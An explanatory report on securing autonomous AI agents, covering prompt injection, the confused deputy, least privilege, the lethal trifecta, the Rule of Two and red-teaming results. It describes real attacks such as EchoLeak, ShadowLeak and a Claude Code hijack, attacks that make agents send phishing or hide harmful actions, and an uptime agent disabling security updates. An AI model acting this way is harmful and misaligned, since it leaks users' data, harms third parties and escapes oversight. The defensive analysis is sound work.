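# Security risks and controls for autonomous AI agents in robots, trading and conversational assistants

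## What is an autonomous agent, and what does securing one involve?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving every step. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to a mailbox, a machine or a brokerage account and lets it act there. Securing an agent means preventing other people from using it to harm its owner or bystanders, and limiting the damage if something goes wrong anyway.

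Such agents used to be tools for developers and are now consumer products. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that the US broker Robinhood was opening trading agents, which take plain-English instructions, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves, and by late September agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is almost 200 times a day for each of those accounts, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

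An agent's risks depend heavily on what it can access or control. An assistant with access to an office worker's email, for example, might search the mailbox, draft replies and send them. It runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a factory, a worker might ask a robot to move the full crates to the loading bay, and a model would turn the spoken request into a series of movements. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from Amazon's warehouses, where robots unload, sort and retrieve items on natural-language instructions.

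The final example is a trading agent with a brokerage account. Under the terms in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an agent connected by a customer can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including balances, positions and order history, but it can place trades only in one dedicated account. It trades without asking for confirmation if the customer has told it to. Robinhood is more cautious with the agents it hosts itself. In *Put institutional power to work*, it advertises an approval step before each trade, on by default.

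### The parts of an agent, and one turn of the loop

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. The model interprets the task and chooses the next step, but it can act on the outside world only through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request. Some tools only fetch information, by searching or reading a file. Others change something, for example by sending an email, running a command or placing an order. The agent's data sources include messages, web pages, camera images and price feeds. Its memory holds what it has learned and done, for one session or permanently.

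Permissions are the remaining part. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that six national cyber agencies wrote together in May 2026, lists permissions separately from tools. This distinction is useful. For example, if the tool is code that sends email, the permission determines whose mailbox it may send from.

Suppose the office worker types, "Tell the supplier we accept the new delivery date." The software around the model combines this request with the developer's standing instructions and anything relevant from memory into a single block of text, the prompt. The model first outputs an instruction to search the mailbox for the supplier's latest message. Ordinary code runs that search, within the assistant's permissions, and adds the message to the prompt. This is the observation. In the decision step, the model drafts a reply and outputs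 a call to the sending tool. In the action step, the code sends the email and feeds the result back to the model. The loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as complete. The owner can add an approval step between the decision and the sending. The same loop runs on camera images and arm movements in the robot, and on quotes and orders in the trading agent.

In conventional software a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, but Kim and colleagues stress that an agent's steps depend on the task and on what the agent reads along the way. The supplier's message appears in the same block of text as the worker's request, so anyone who can write to that mailbox has some influence over what the agent does next.

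Many automated systems in factories and markets don't use a language model. A trading algorithm may send orders by fixed rules, and a robot controller may repeat one programmed path for years. The US standards agency NIST would not count these as AI agents, because its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says an agent system must contain at least one generative AI model. They still belong in this discussion because they move money and machinery without a person approving each step. An intruder with the right password can misuse them, and a faulty one can do damage without an intruder. Newer agents also tend to rely on them. For example, a language model may choose a robot's task, but a controller still drives the motors. Both industries also had ways of restraining unattended machines before language models arrived, so it matters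 whether those methods still work with a model in charge.

### Security and safety

Engineers in these fields distinguish between security and safety, and the difference determines which defences make sense. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two by intent. Security deals with harm that someone causes on purpose by attacking a system's data, software or operation, while safety deals with harm that happens without an attacker, through a bug, a badly specified goal or an unforeseen situation.

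Their example is a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number that she computes from the text. Bob repeats the calculation and notices if the numbers differ. But a checksum is useless against Eve, who can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a defence that catches random faults in a machine may do nothing against a person who is looking for its weak spot.

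Not everyone separates safety from security by intent. Lin and colleagues point out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. The distinction by intent is still more useful for agents, as long as it isn't treated as absolute, because a security breach can cause a safety failure. For example, an attacker who takes over a self-driving car can crash it. Menon and Vidalis note that a breach may also remove a system's protections, by disabling a backup or by breaking the separation between safety-critical code and the rest. This is dangerous around a factory robot, where people stand close to the machine because they trust those protections.

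An agent can also create a security risk when nobody has attacked it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because they force a reboot. This leaves the system exposed to anyone who knows the unpatched flaw. NIST counts cases like this among the security risks of agents because a model that no one has tampered with can still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system.

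Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue that safety and security professionals have the same job, preventing losses. They recommend starting the analysis with the system states that make a loss possible rather than with a list of threats. This advice is useful for agents, but it has limits. A fence around a robot works regardless of what made the arm move. A software stop function works against a fault, but an intruder may be able to tamper with it.

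### Four routes to harm

An agent can cause harm in four ways: hijacked input, stolen credentials or compromised software, misuse by an authorised user, and its own unrequested action. The last can happen without an attacker. Kim and colleagues, who study attacks, group attackers by level of access into outsiders who can only alter material the agent will read, users who can address it directly, and insiders who can reach its components.

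For agents that run on language models, hijacked input mostly means prompt injection, which is text or other input that an agent treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person talking to the agent. Chhabra and colleagues give the example of a user who gets a customer support chatbot to disregard its operator's guidelines and hand over internal data. The user is allowed to talk to the chatbot but has no authority to change its rules.

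In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions somewhere the agent will read them, rather than sending them to the agent directly. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs with a language model. A candidate without an account on that system can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions, the subject of its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

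Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate, so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, because a model gets one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Developers can make attacks harder by training the model to give their instructions priority or by labeling untrusted passages. But nothing in the model enforces the boundary, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

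Hijacked input can be false data that contains no instruction. Kim and colleagues give the example of attacker-supplied values for sensitive financial parameters. Such data can also mislead a trading algorithm that has no language model, and a forged sensor reading could do the same to a robot controller.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials does not need to trick the agent. Agents identify themselves to other services with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that attackers can steal these when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them carelessly. A thief with a trading agent's key can send orders in its name, and the logs will show them as coming from a trusted identity. Attackers can also work from inside the agent by compromising its software. Most agents depend on tools that other companies write, and attackers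 publish malicious tools under the same names as legitimate ones, or similar names. Attackers with deeper access can corrupt the model during training or plant false entries in the agent's memory.

An authorised user can also misuse an agent. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, a company has an agent that installs software patches and can write to almost any file on the company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs. The insider is allowed to use the agent, and the agent is allowed to delete the files, but the company never decided whether this employee should be able to have logs deleted.

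Unrequested action covers what an agent does wrong when no one is attacking it. The uptime agent met its goal as written but defeated the goal's purpose, a failure that researchers call specification gaming. Often the cause is more ordinary, and Robinhood warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions or act on outdated information. Chhabra and colleagues use "unintentional prompt injection" for a badly worded request that happens to override an agent's standing rules. That stretches the term, since this is a safety failure with no attacker, even though it looks like an attack in the logs.

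### The confused deputy and least privilege

The insider with the patch agent is an example of an old problem called the confused deputy, in which someone misuses a trusted agent to do what they lack the rights to do themselves. The name comes from Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the output, and the compiler overwrote it.

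Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company. It could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when someone widened the compiler's permissions. An email assistant has the same problem whenever it reads a stranger's message with its owner's permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because the usual fix, making the program keep the two authorities separate, is not available inside a model.

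The remaining option is to limit what a confused agent can do. David C passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An assistant reading mail from an unknown sender would then have no access to any tool the sender could not use. The drawback is that the assistant couldn't answer a stranger's email from its owner's account without someone stepping in.

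The broader principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its present task needs. It goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* states that programs and users should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". An assistant that summarises the morning's mail needs to read one mailbox, but it does not need to send mail or have write access to every inbox in the company. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists such company-wide write access as an example of what organisations grant too freely.

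Applying a rule from 1975 to agents takes some work. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST's call that basic cybersecurity principles still hold for agents but need adapting. One difficulty is that an agent's job changes with every request. An administrator can list a payroll program's needs once, but an agent that gets all its permissions at start-up will hold many that its current task doesn't need, and an attacker can use those too.

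Robinhood's arrangement for connected agents partly follows the principle. The dedicated account keeps the agent from trading with the rest of the customer's money, but the agent can read far more than most tasks require. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock can also read the order history of the customer's other accounts, which it does not need.

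## How do access and autonomy set the size of the risk?

An agent's access is the data it can read and the systems, money or machinery it can act on. Its autonomy is how much it does before a person or an independent check can step in. Either can change without the other. For example, Robinhood's terms for connected agents cover which accounts an agent can read and trade in separately from whether it must ask before each trade.

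Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the example of a calculator to show how access and autonomy differ. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has almost no access, but it may run in the background all day with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools and still ask its user for feedback before it acts. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable model consult someone before every step.

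Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, makes the same distinction in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which describes four versions of a software engineering agent. The most limited can list the files in a directory but needs approval to read one. A version with more autonomy can search and read any file to diagnose a fault but can't change anything. A version with more access can browse the web and modify files, but only with approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. The version with more of both writes, tests and deploys code on its own.

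Access and autonomy also vary separately in practice. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude score almost a million tool calls by customers' agents from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. These scores are rough because Anthropic could not tell whether the trades or the chemicals were real, and a risk of 2.2 seems low for an agent trading with someone's savings.

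### Reading, changing and communicating

An agent may be able to read data, change things, or communicate with the outside world, and it helps to consider these kinds of access separately. IMDA treats read-only access as less risky than write access, since an agent that can only read a database cannot damage it. But read access also gives an agent data it could leak, and nobody can reliably reverse a leak. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. An approval step can stop a bad reply from going out, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records and may disclose them by another route its permissions allow.

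Stolen data can leave an agent by more routes than people expect. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any web request can carry it, even a request to load an image. A tool that appears only to read the web can therefore also send data out.

Some agents' access is hard to list. IMDA's example is the computer-use agent, which clicks and types in a browser and can do anything there that a person could. Memory also adds to access, because an agent that keeps customer data between sessions can leak it long after finishing the task that required it.

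### Levels of autonomy

Engineers were grading autonomy long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment, and notes that regulators now rely on the levels of driving automation. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These range from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only monitor it.

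Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that handle money, use four levels:

| Level | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses data and makes recommendations | Take every action |
| 1, supervised | Carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits | Approve exceptions |
| 2, delegated | Carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy | Review periodically |
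| 3, fully autonomous | Manages a portfolio or a financial operation | Set goals and constraints |

The scale also works outside finance if we read "transaction" as "action". The office worker's email assistant is at Level 1 if it searches the mailbox freely but needs approval to send. It moves to Level 2 if the company lets it answer suppliers by itself under a general policy. The factory robot is at Level 1 because moving crates to the loading bay is a pre-approved job in a fixed area and a person handles anything unusual. An agent connected to Robinhood that trades without confirmation is at Level 2 if the customer limits it to certain stocks and amounts, or Level 3 if the only instruction is to grow the account.

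The agents that Robinhood hosts itself, which ask for approval before each trade by default, fall somewhere between Levels 0 and 1. Mao and colleagues call these "co-pilot systems" and exclude them from their definition of an autonomous financial agent, along with trading algorithms that follow fixed rules. Excluding the algorithms makes sense for a study of language models, but it leaves out programs that can send orders very quickly without anyone approving them.

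The scale is also limited because it is based on who makes the decisions and mostly leaves out how quickly someone can intervene. The robot is at Level 1, which sounds closely supervised, but its arm can complete a dangerous movement before the supervisor reacts.

Some scales mix autonomy with ability. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents from scripted chatbots at Level 1 to lifelong assistants with human values at Level 5. An owner who wants less autonomy on that scale has to choose a less capable agent. The scales from Feng and Mao are more useful for security because an owner can move the same agent down a level by adding an approval step.

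Owners often give agents more autonomy as they come to trust them. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still paying attention. But an agent that was safe because someone checked each step may later run with the same access and no checks.

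### Two rules about combinations

Some kinds of access are much more dangerous together than apart. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An assistant with all three can read an email from a stranger, follow instructions hidden in it, and send the stranger the contents of the user's mailbox. Willison advises users never to combine the three, because nobody knows how to make a model ignore such instructions every time.

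Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. External communication is usually the easiest to restrict, and Willison praises ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode for limiting the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI had begun rolling the mode out to personal accounts by June 2026. Hostile instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, but they can't lift the limits, which are fixed rules that no model evaluates. The mode makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk.

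Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta only covers data theft. For example, a hijacked assistant that cannot send anything out could still delete the whole mailbox.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) deals with this by adding changes to the list. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
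- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta says the agent must not work autonomously and needs supervision, through an approval step or another reliable check. Meta gives three ways to fix an email agent that has all three. It could process mail only from trusted senders, run without access to sensitive data, or send new mail only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

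A connected Robinhood agent that reads news on the web and trades without confirmation has all three properties. Meta's rule would require it to be supervised, but Robinhood leaves that choice to the customer.

In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objects to the rule because untrusted input and the ability to change things can together do harm even without private data. For example, a robot that obeys anyone who speaks to it could hit someone even if it held no private data. The owner could count the robot's arm as a sensitive system, which would bring the robot under the supervision requirement, but careful people might disagree about that classification.

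Long-term memory is another difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. Mao and colleagues warn that planted memories carry over into later sessions, so an agent could start a session with no apparent untrusted input and still act on something an attacker wrote a week earlier. Owners would need to treat the memory as untrusted unless they control what goes into it.

Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

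### How large can a loss get?

The two rules help an owner decide which designs to avoid, but they don't give the size of a possible loss. For money, a simple formula gives a rough upper limit:

**loss ≤ actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until stopped**

If the agent can only reach a limited amount of money, the loss also cannot exceed that amount.

Suppose an agent that pays invoices starts making two wrong payments of $500 each minute, and someone stops it after 30 minutes. The loss is 2 × $500 × 30, or $30,000. If the agent can only draw on an account holding $5,000, the company loses at most $5,000, because the money runs out after ten payments. The cap has to apply to the total, since a limit of $5,000 per payment would still allow every $500 payment through.

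Now suppose a person must approve each payment. If the reviewer misses the first wrong payment but catches the second and stops the agent, the loss is $500. This is the best of the three results, but unlike the account limit, it depends on the reviewer paying attention, and people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. If the reviewer has only a one in seven chance of catching each wrong payment, six will get through on average before the first catch, for a loss of $3,000.

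The owner should try to limit what OpenAI calls an agent's "maximum completed effect," the most serious outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. For the invoice agent with a capped account and no approval step, that is the loss of the full $5,000.

Which term in the formula matters most depends on the domain. For an assistant it is usually harm per action, since one email can disclose a whole customer list and stopping the assistant a minute later won't help. For a robot it is the time until someone or something stops it, measured in fractions of a second. A person watching the arm may be too slow, so the stop has to be automatic. For a trading system it is often the number of actions per minute, because a small error per order becomes a large loss at high speed. In 2012, faulty software cost the US broker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in under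 an hour.

### Where the formula fails

The formula does not work for injuries or leaked medical records, because it assumes that harm stops when the agent stops and that money can measure the harm. Even in finance, a bad investment can keep losing value after someone switches off the agent that bought it. Mao and colleagues also describe the risk that many trading agents built on similar models react to the same false news. Together they may push the price down even if each stays within its own limit, so capping individual agents does not prevent this.

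A payment can also commit the agent's owner to more than the amount paid. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be permitted, so a spending limit would not stop the renewal, even though it is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

IMDA lists reversibility among the factors that determine how serious an agent's error is. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can move it, but it can't unsend an email to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in a sample of a million.

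Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, used reversibility to decide how much autonomy to give its IT support agent. IMDA reports that Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, went into the lowest tier, which the agent handles without an engineer. A reviewer audits a selection of these every two weeks. For another 30%, such as fixing links between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The remaining 10% includes security changes and software releases.

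This is a sensible way to divide the work, although password resets are an odd choice for the lowest tier. Dayos counts them as fully reversible, but whether an action is reversible also depends on what it makes possible. The company can reset a password again, but an impostor who obtains a reset may have read confidential files by the time anyone notices.

### Would a more reliable model make access limits unnecessary?

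Access limits are inconvenient, and some people hope better models will make them unnecessary. Su and colleagues argue that agents should not rely solely on static access controls, and that safety should come from an agent's ability to anticipate failures and adjust its behaviour. The best evidence for this view comes from Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval steps with an automatic check that blocks risky actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company tested it with 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each, and all 720 attempts failed.

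Anthropic also compared auto mode with human reviewers. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

These are strong results, but they don't show that access limits are unnecessary. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The uncertainty is larger than that because the test repeated 72 scenarios, and real attackers can invent new ones. In a separate test with attacks designed to find its weaknesses, auto mode missed 7% of attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Less than three weeks after the announcement, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that usually got past auto mode, as Willison (2026) describes in *Breaking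 Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Crosley (2026) notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this result was based on only a handful of runs.

Willison summarises a 2025 study in which researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt and try again. The attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. Even if a defence fails only 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

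A more reliable model makes failures less frequent, but not smaller. Even if the invoice agent went wrong once a decade instead of once a month, it could still lose $30,000 in half an hour. A better model also does not help against a thief who has the agent's credentials. OpenAI says that authorisation controls must remain effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. The Dubai financial regulator (DFSA) similarly argues in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) that the implications of agents depend on their access and the controls around them as well as on the model's capability.

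The objection is much stronger as an argument about autonomy. Removing some approval steps makes sense if an automatic check catches far more dangerous actions than a tired reviewer does. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people for constant approval, but he still wants to run agents without the data or tools that could cause serious harm. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

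Mao and colleagues note that overly strict spending policies get in the way of legitimate work, so a company should set its limits with its normal payments in mind. If the invoice agent rarely pays out more than $3,000 between top-ups, the $5,000 cap would almost never interfere with its work. A good record might justify no longer requiring approval for each payment, but the company would gain very little by removing the cap.

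## What goes wrong with conversational assistants that can act?

A chatbot without tools can do harm only through its answers, so someone has to believe a bad answer and act on it. Each ability a developer adds gives the model a way to do damage without anyone acting on its answers. Suppose the office worker's assistant starts as a plain chatbot. The company then lets it read the web, gives it access to the mailbox and shared files, turns on lasting memory, installs extra tools, and finally lets it send messages and buy things.

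### Web pages and private data

When an assistant can read the web, strangers can put text in front of the model. If the worker asks the assistant to compare three suppliers, one supplier can hide a line on its website telling the model to recommend it. The worker then gets slanted advice with no sign that anything is wrong. The harm is limited because the assistant has nothing for an attacker to steal yet and the worker still makes the decision.

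Once the assistant can also read the mailbox and files, it can leak them. The security company Aim Security showed this in 2025 with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces the flaw to the combination of an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and a way to send web requests out. In the researchers' controlled test, Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe, without the victim having to click on anything.

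Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known exploitation against customers. It still rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, calls the flaw the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. The attack worked on a real product, but researchers carried it out.

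*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data left only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the problem that July. EchoLeak was worse because it needed no click, which was the last point where a person might have noticed something odd.

Other companies' assistants have had similar flaws. ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make it search for sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker's website. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Again there was no evidence of real victims, but such evidence would have been hard to find because the data was sent from the research agent's servers rather than the user's computer.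 An employer searching its own security logs might have found nothing.

A comparable case from 2026 involved Claude, whose web-reading tool Anthropic had designed to prevent this kind of leak. Ordinary code restricted the tool to the exact addresses that the user had typed or that a companion search tool had returned, so an instruction to attach private data to an address and visit it would fail. In July, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a loophole and got Claude to leak its memories of past conversations. Willison had admired the design, and it did block the obvious attack, but a fixed rule protects only against the routes its designers thought of.

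### Lasting memory

Paul's attack did not require a connected mailbox. A user who has never connected one may still have told a chatbot about an illness or a dispute at work.

Someone can also corrupt an assistant's memory. Suppose the office worker's assistant reads a web page with hidden text that leads it to save a note saying that a supplier has changed its bank account. Nothing bad happens that day. Three weeks later the worker asks it to prepare a payment to the supplier, and it fills in the attacker's account number. By then the page may have disappeared, and the false note sits among dozens of true ones. (Security engineers also use "memory corruption" for an unrelated kind of bug, in which a program overwrites part of a computer's working memory.)

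The note remains after the user closes and restarts the assistant, although restarting fixes many other chatbot problems. The attack is also hard to investigate, because the session in which the payment went wrong may contain no hostile text except the assistant's own note.

Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. If the worker once says "just approve it" about a $40 invoice, an assistant might save this as a general preference. The worker would probably not discover the mistake until the assistant approved something more expensive.

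### Add-ons and the power to send

Companies extend assistants with add-ons, often written by someone else. A malicious add-on can do harm through its code, which runs with whatever permissions the owner has given it. Its description of what the tool is for also goes into the prompt, so an instruction injected there can reach the model even if the model never uses the tool. Checking an add-on once is not enough, because its developer, or someone who has broken into the developer's account, can change it in a later update.

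Legitimate tools are also dangerous in a hijacked assistant, especially if they can run commands. TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes an attack on Anthropic's coding agent that began with a request to summarise a web page. The agent was in auto mode, so it chose its tools and ran them without asking. A series of small decisions led to the hijack, and TNW notes that each was defensible and that nobody approved the chain. An approval step might not have helped much, because a person who saw the requests one at a time could reasonably have agreed to each.

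An assistant that can send messages can be made to harm people who have never used it. In January 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested whether attackers could make an agent send a personalised phishing email to everyone its user was meeting that day. Such an email is much more convincing than ordinary spam because it comes from a colleague's real account and mentions a real meeting. In other tests the attackers tried to make the agent send a login code to a stranger, or email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI added new attacks involving phishing, bulk data theft and running an untrusted program, and it frequently got the agent to follow these malicious instructions.

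An assistant with access to payments can make unauthorised purchases. Attackers now practise triggering such purchases in security competitions, along with theft and deletion. Unlike a leaked file, the money may be recoverable if a bank or shop agrees to reverse the payment.

A hijacked assistant can do harm without sending a message or making a payment. For example, it could mark a worker's email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the morning summary. The worker would miss the deadline and probably blame an oversight. This attack works even if the assistant can't send email, as long as it can change the mailbox.

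### How often do attacks succeed?

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the model, the task and the attacker's skill, so a single number can be misleading. CAISI showed this in January 2025 with tests in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent encounters an attack while doing a normal task. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the best at resisting attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

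The team developed these attacks on one group of tasks and measured them on another, so the 81% does not come from tailoring an attack to the test questions. The attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging environments not used in development. The model is now two years old, so the 81% is a historical figure, but the jump is consistent with the later study of 12 published defences, most of which failed once attackers could adapt.

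Attackers can also succeed more often by repeating an attack. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed. The average reached only 80% because the tasks differed a lot, and some resisted most of the attempts. Calculations that assume the same independent chance for every attempt can therefore overstate what an attacker gains from persistence.

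The largest public source of figures is a competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with CAISI, the UK institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for a total of $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants hijacked every model at least once.

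Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. The text had to make the agent take a specific harmful action, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide that action. The missed deadline described above was one of the scenarios. Requiring concealment is realistic because users mostly read the final answer and rarely read long logs of tool calls.

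The models differed widely. These are five of the 13:

| Model | Success rate per attempt | Roughly one success in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 attempts |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 attempts |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 attempts |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 attempts |

The most vulnerable model was thus 17 times as easy to hijack as the most robust. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Across the models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between resistance and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The researchers think a developer's training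 methods matter more. A company choosing a model for its assistant therefore can't assume that the most capable one is the safest.

Attack success rates also varied with the kind of work. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using specialised tools for jobs such as shopping, finance and healthcare, 3.1% against agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. This is a concern for office assistants, which mostly use specialised tools. Some models did not follow this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was weakest when operating a computer, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded.

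Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates, with good reason, as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. Most of the models also ran without the extra reasoning step that many of them offer, which seemed to help the one model that the team tested with and without it.

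"Upper bound" still seems too strong. The rates average over all participants, including beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. An expert's rate would be higher. The rates also exclude hijackings that the agent's final answer revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also passed the test of the final answer and counted towards its official rate. If a password is stolen, it makes little difference whether the assistant mentions the theft afterwards. Finally, the attacks had only one turn to work, so the competition did not measure planted memories.

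Attackers also need less inside knowledge than the rules gave them. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. When the team reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, the success rate ranged from 44% to 81%, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. So an attacker can develop an attack against a strong model and then use it on assistants built on weaker ones.

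The competition tested models from 2025, and newer results are mixed. According to VentureBeat, the system card (safety report) that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 lists no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Against an agent working through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

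In the competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 in computer-use scenarios had succeeded 1.1% of the time. The rate for Opus 4.6 was sixteen times as high, but it came from a test with different attacks and tasks. Success rates are useful for comparing models within one test, but comparisons between tests are mostly meaningless.

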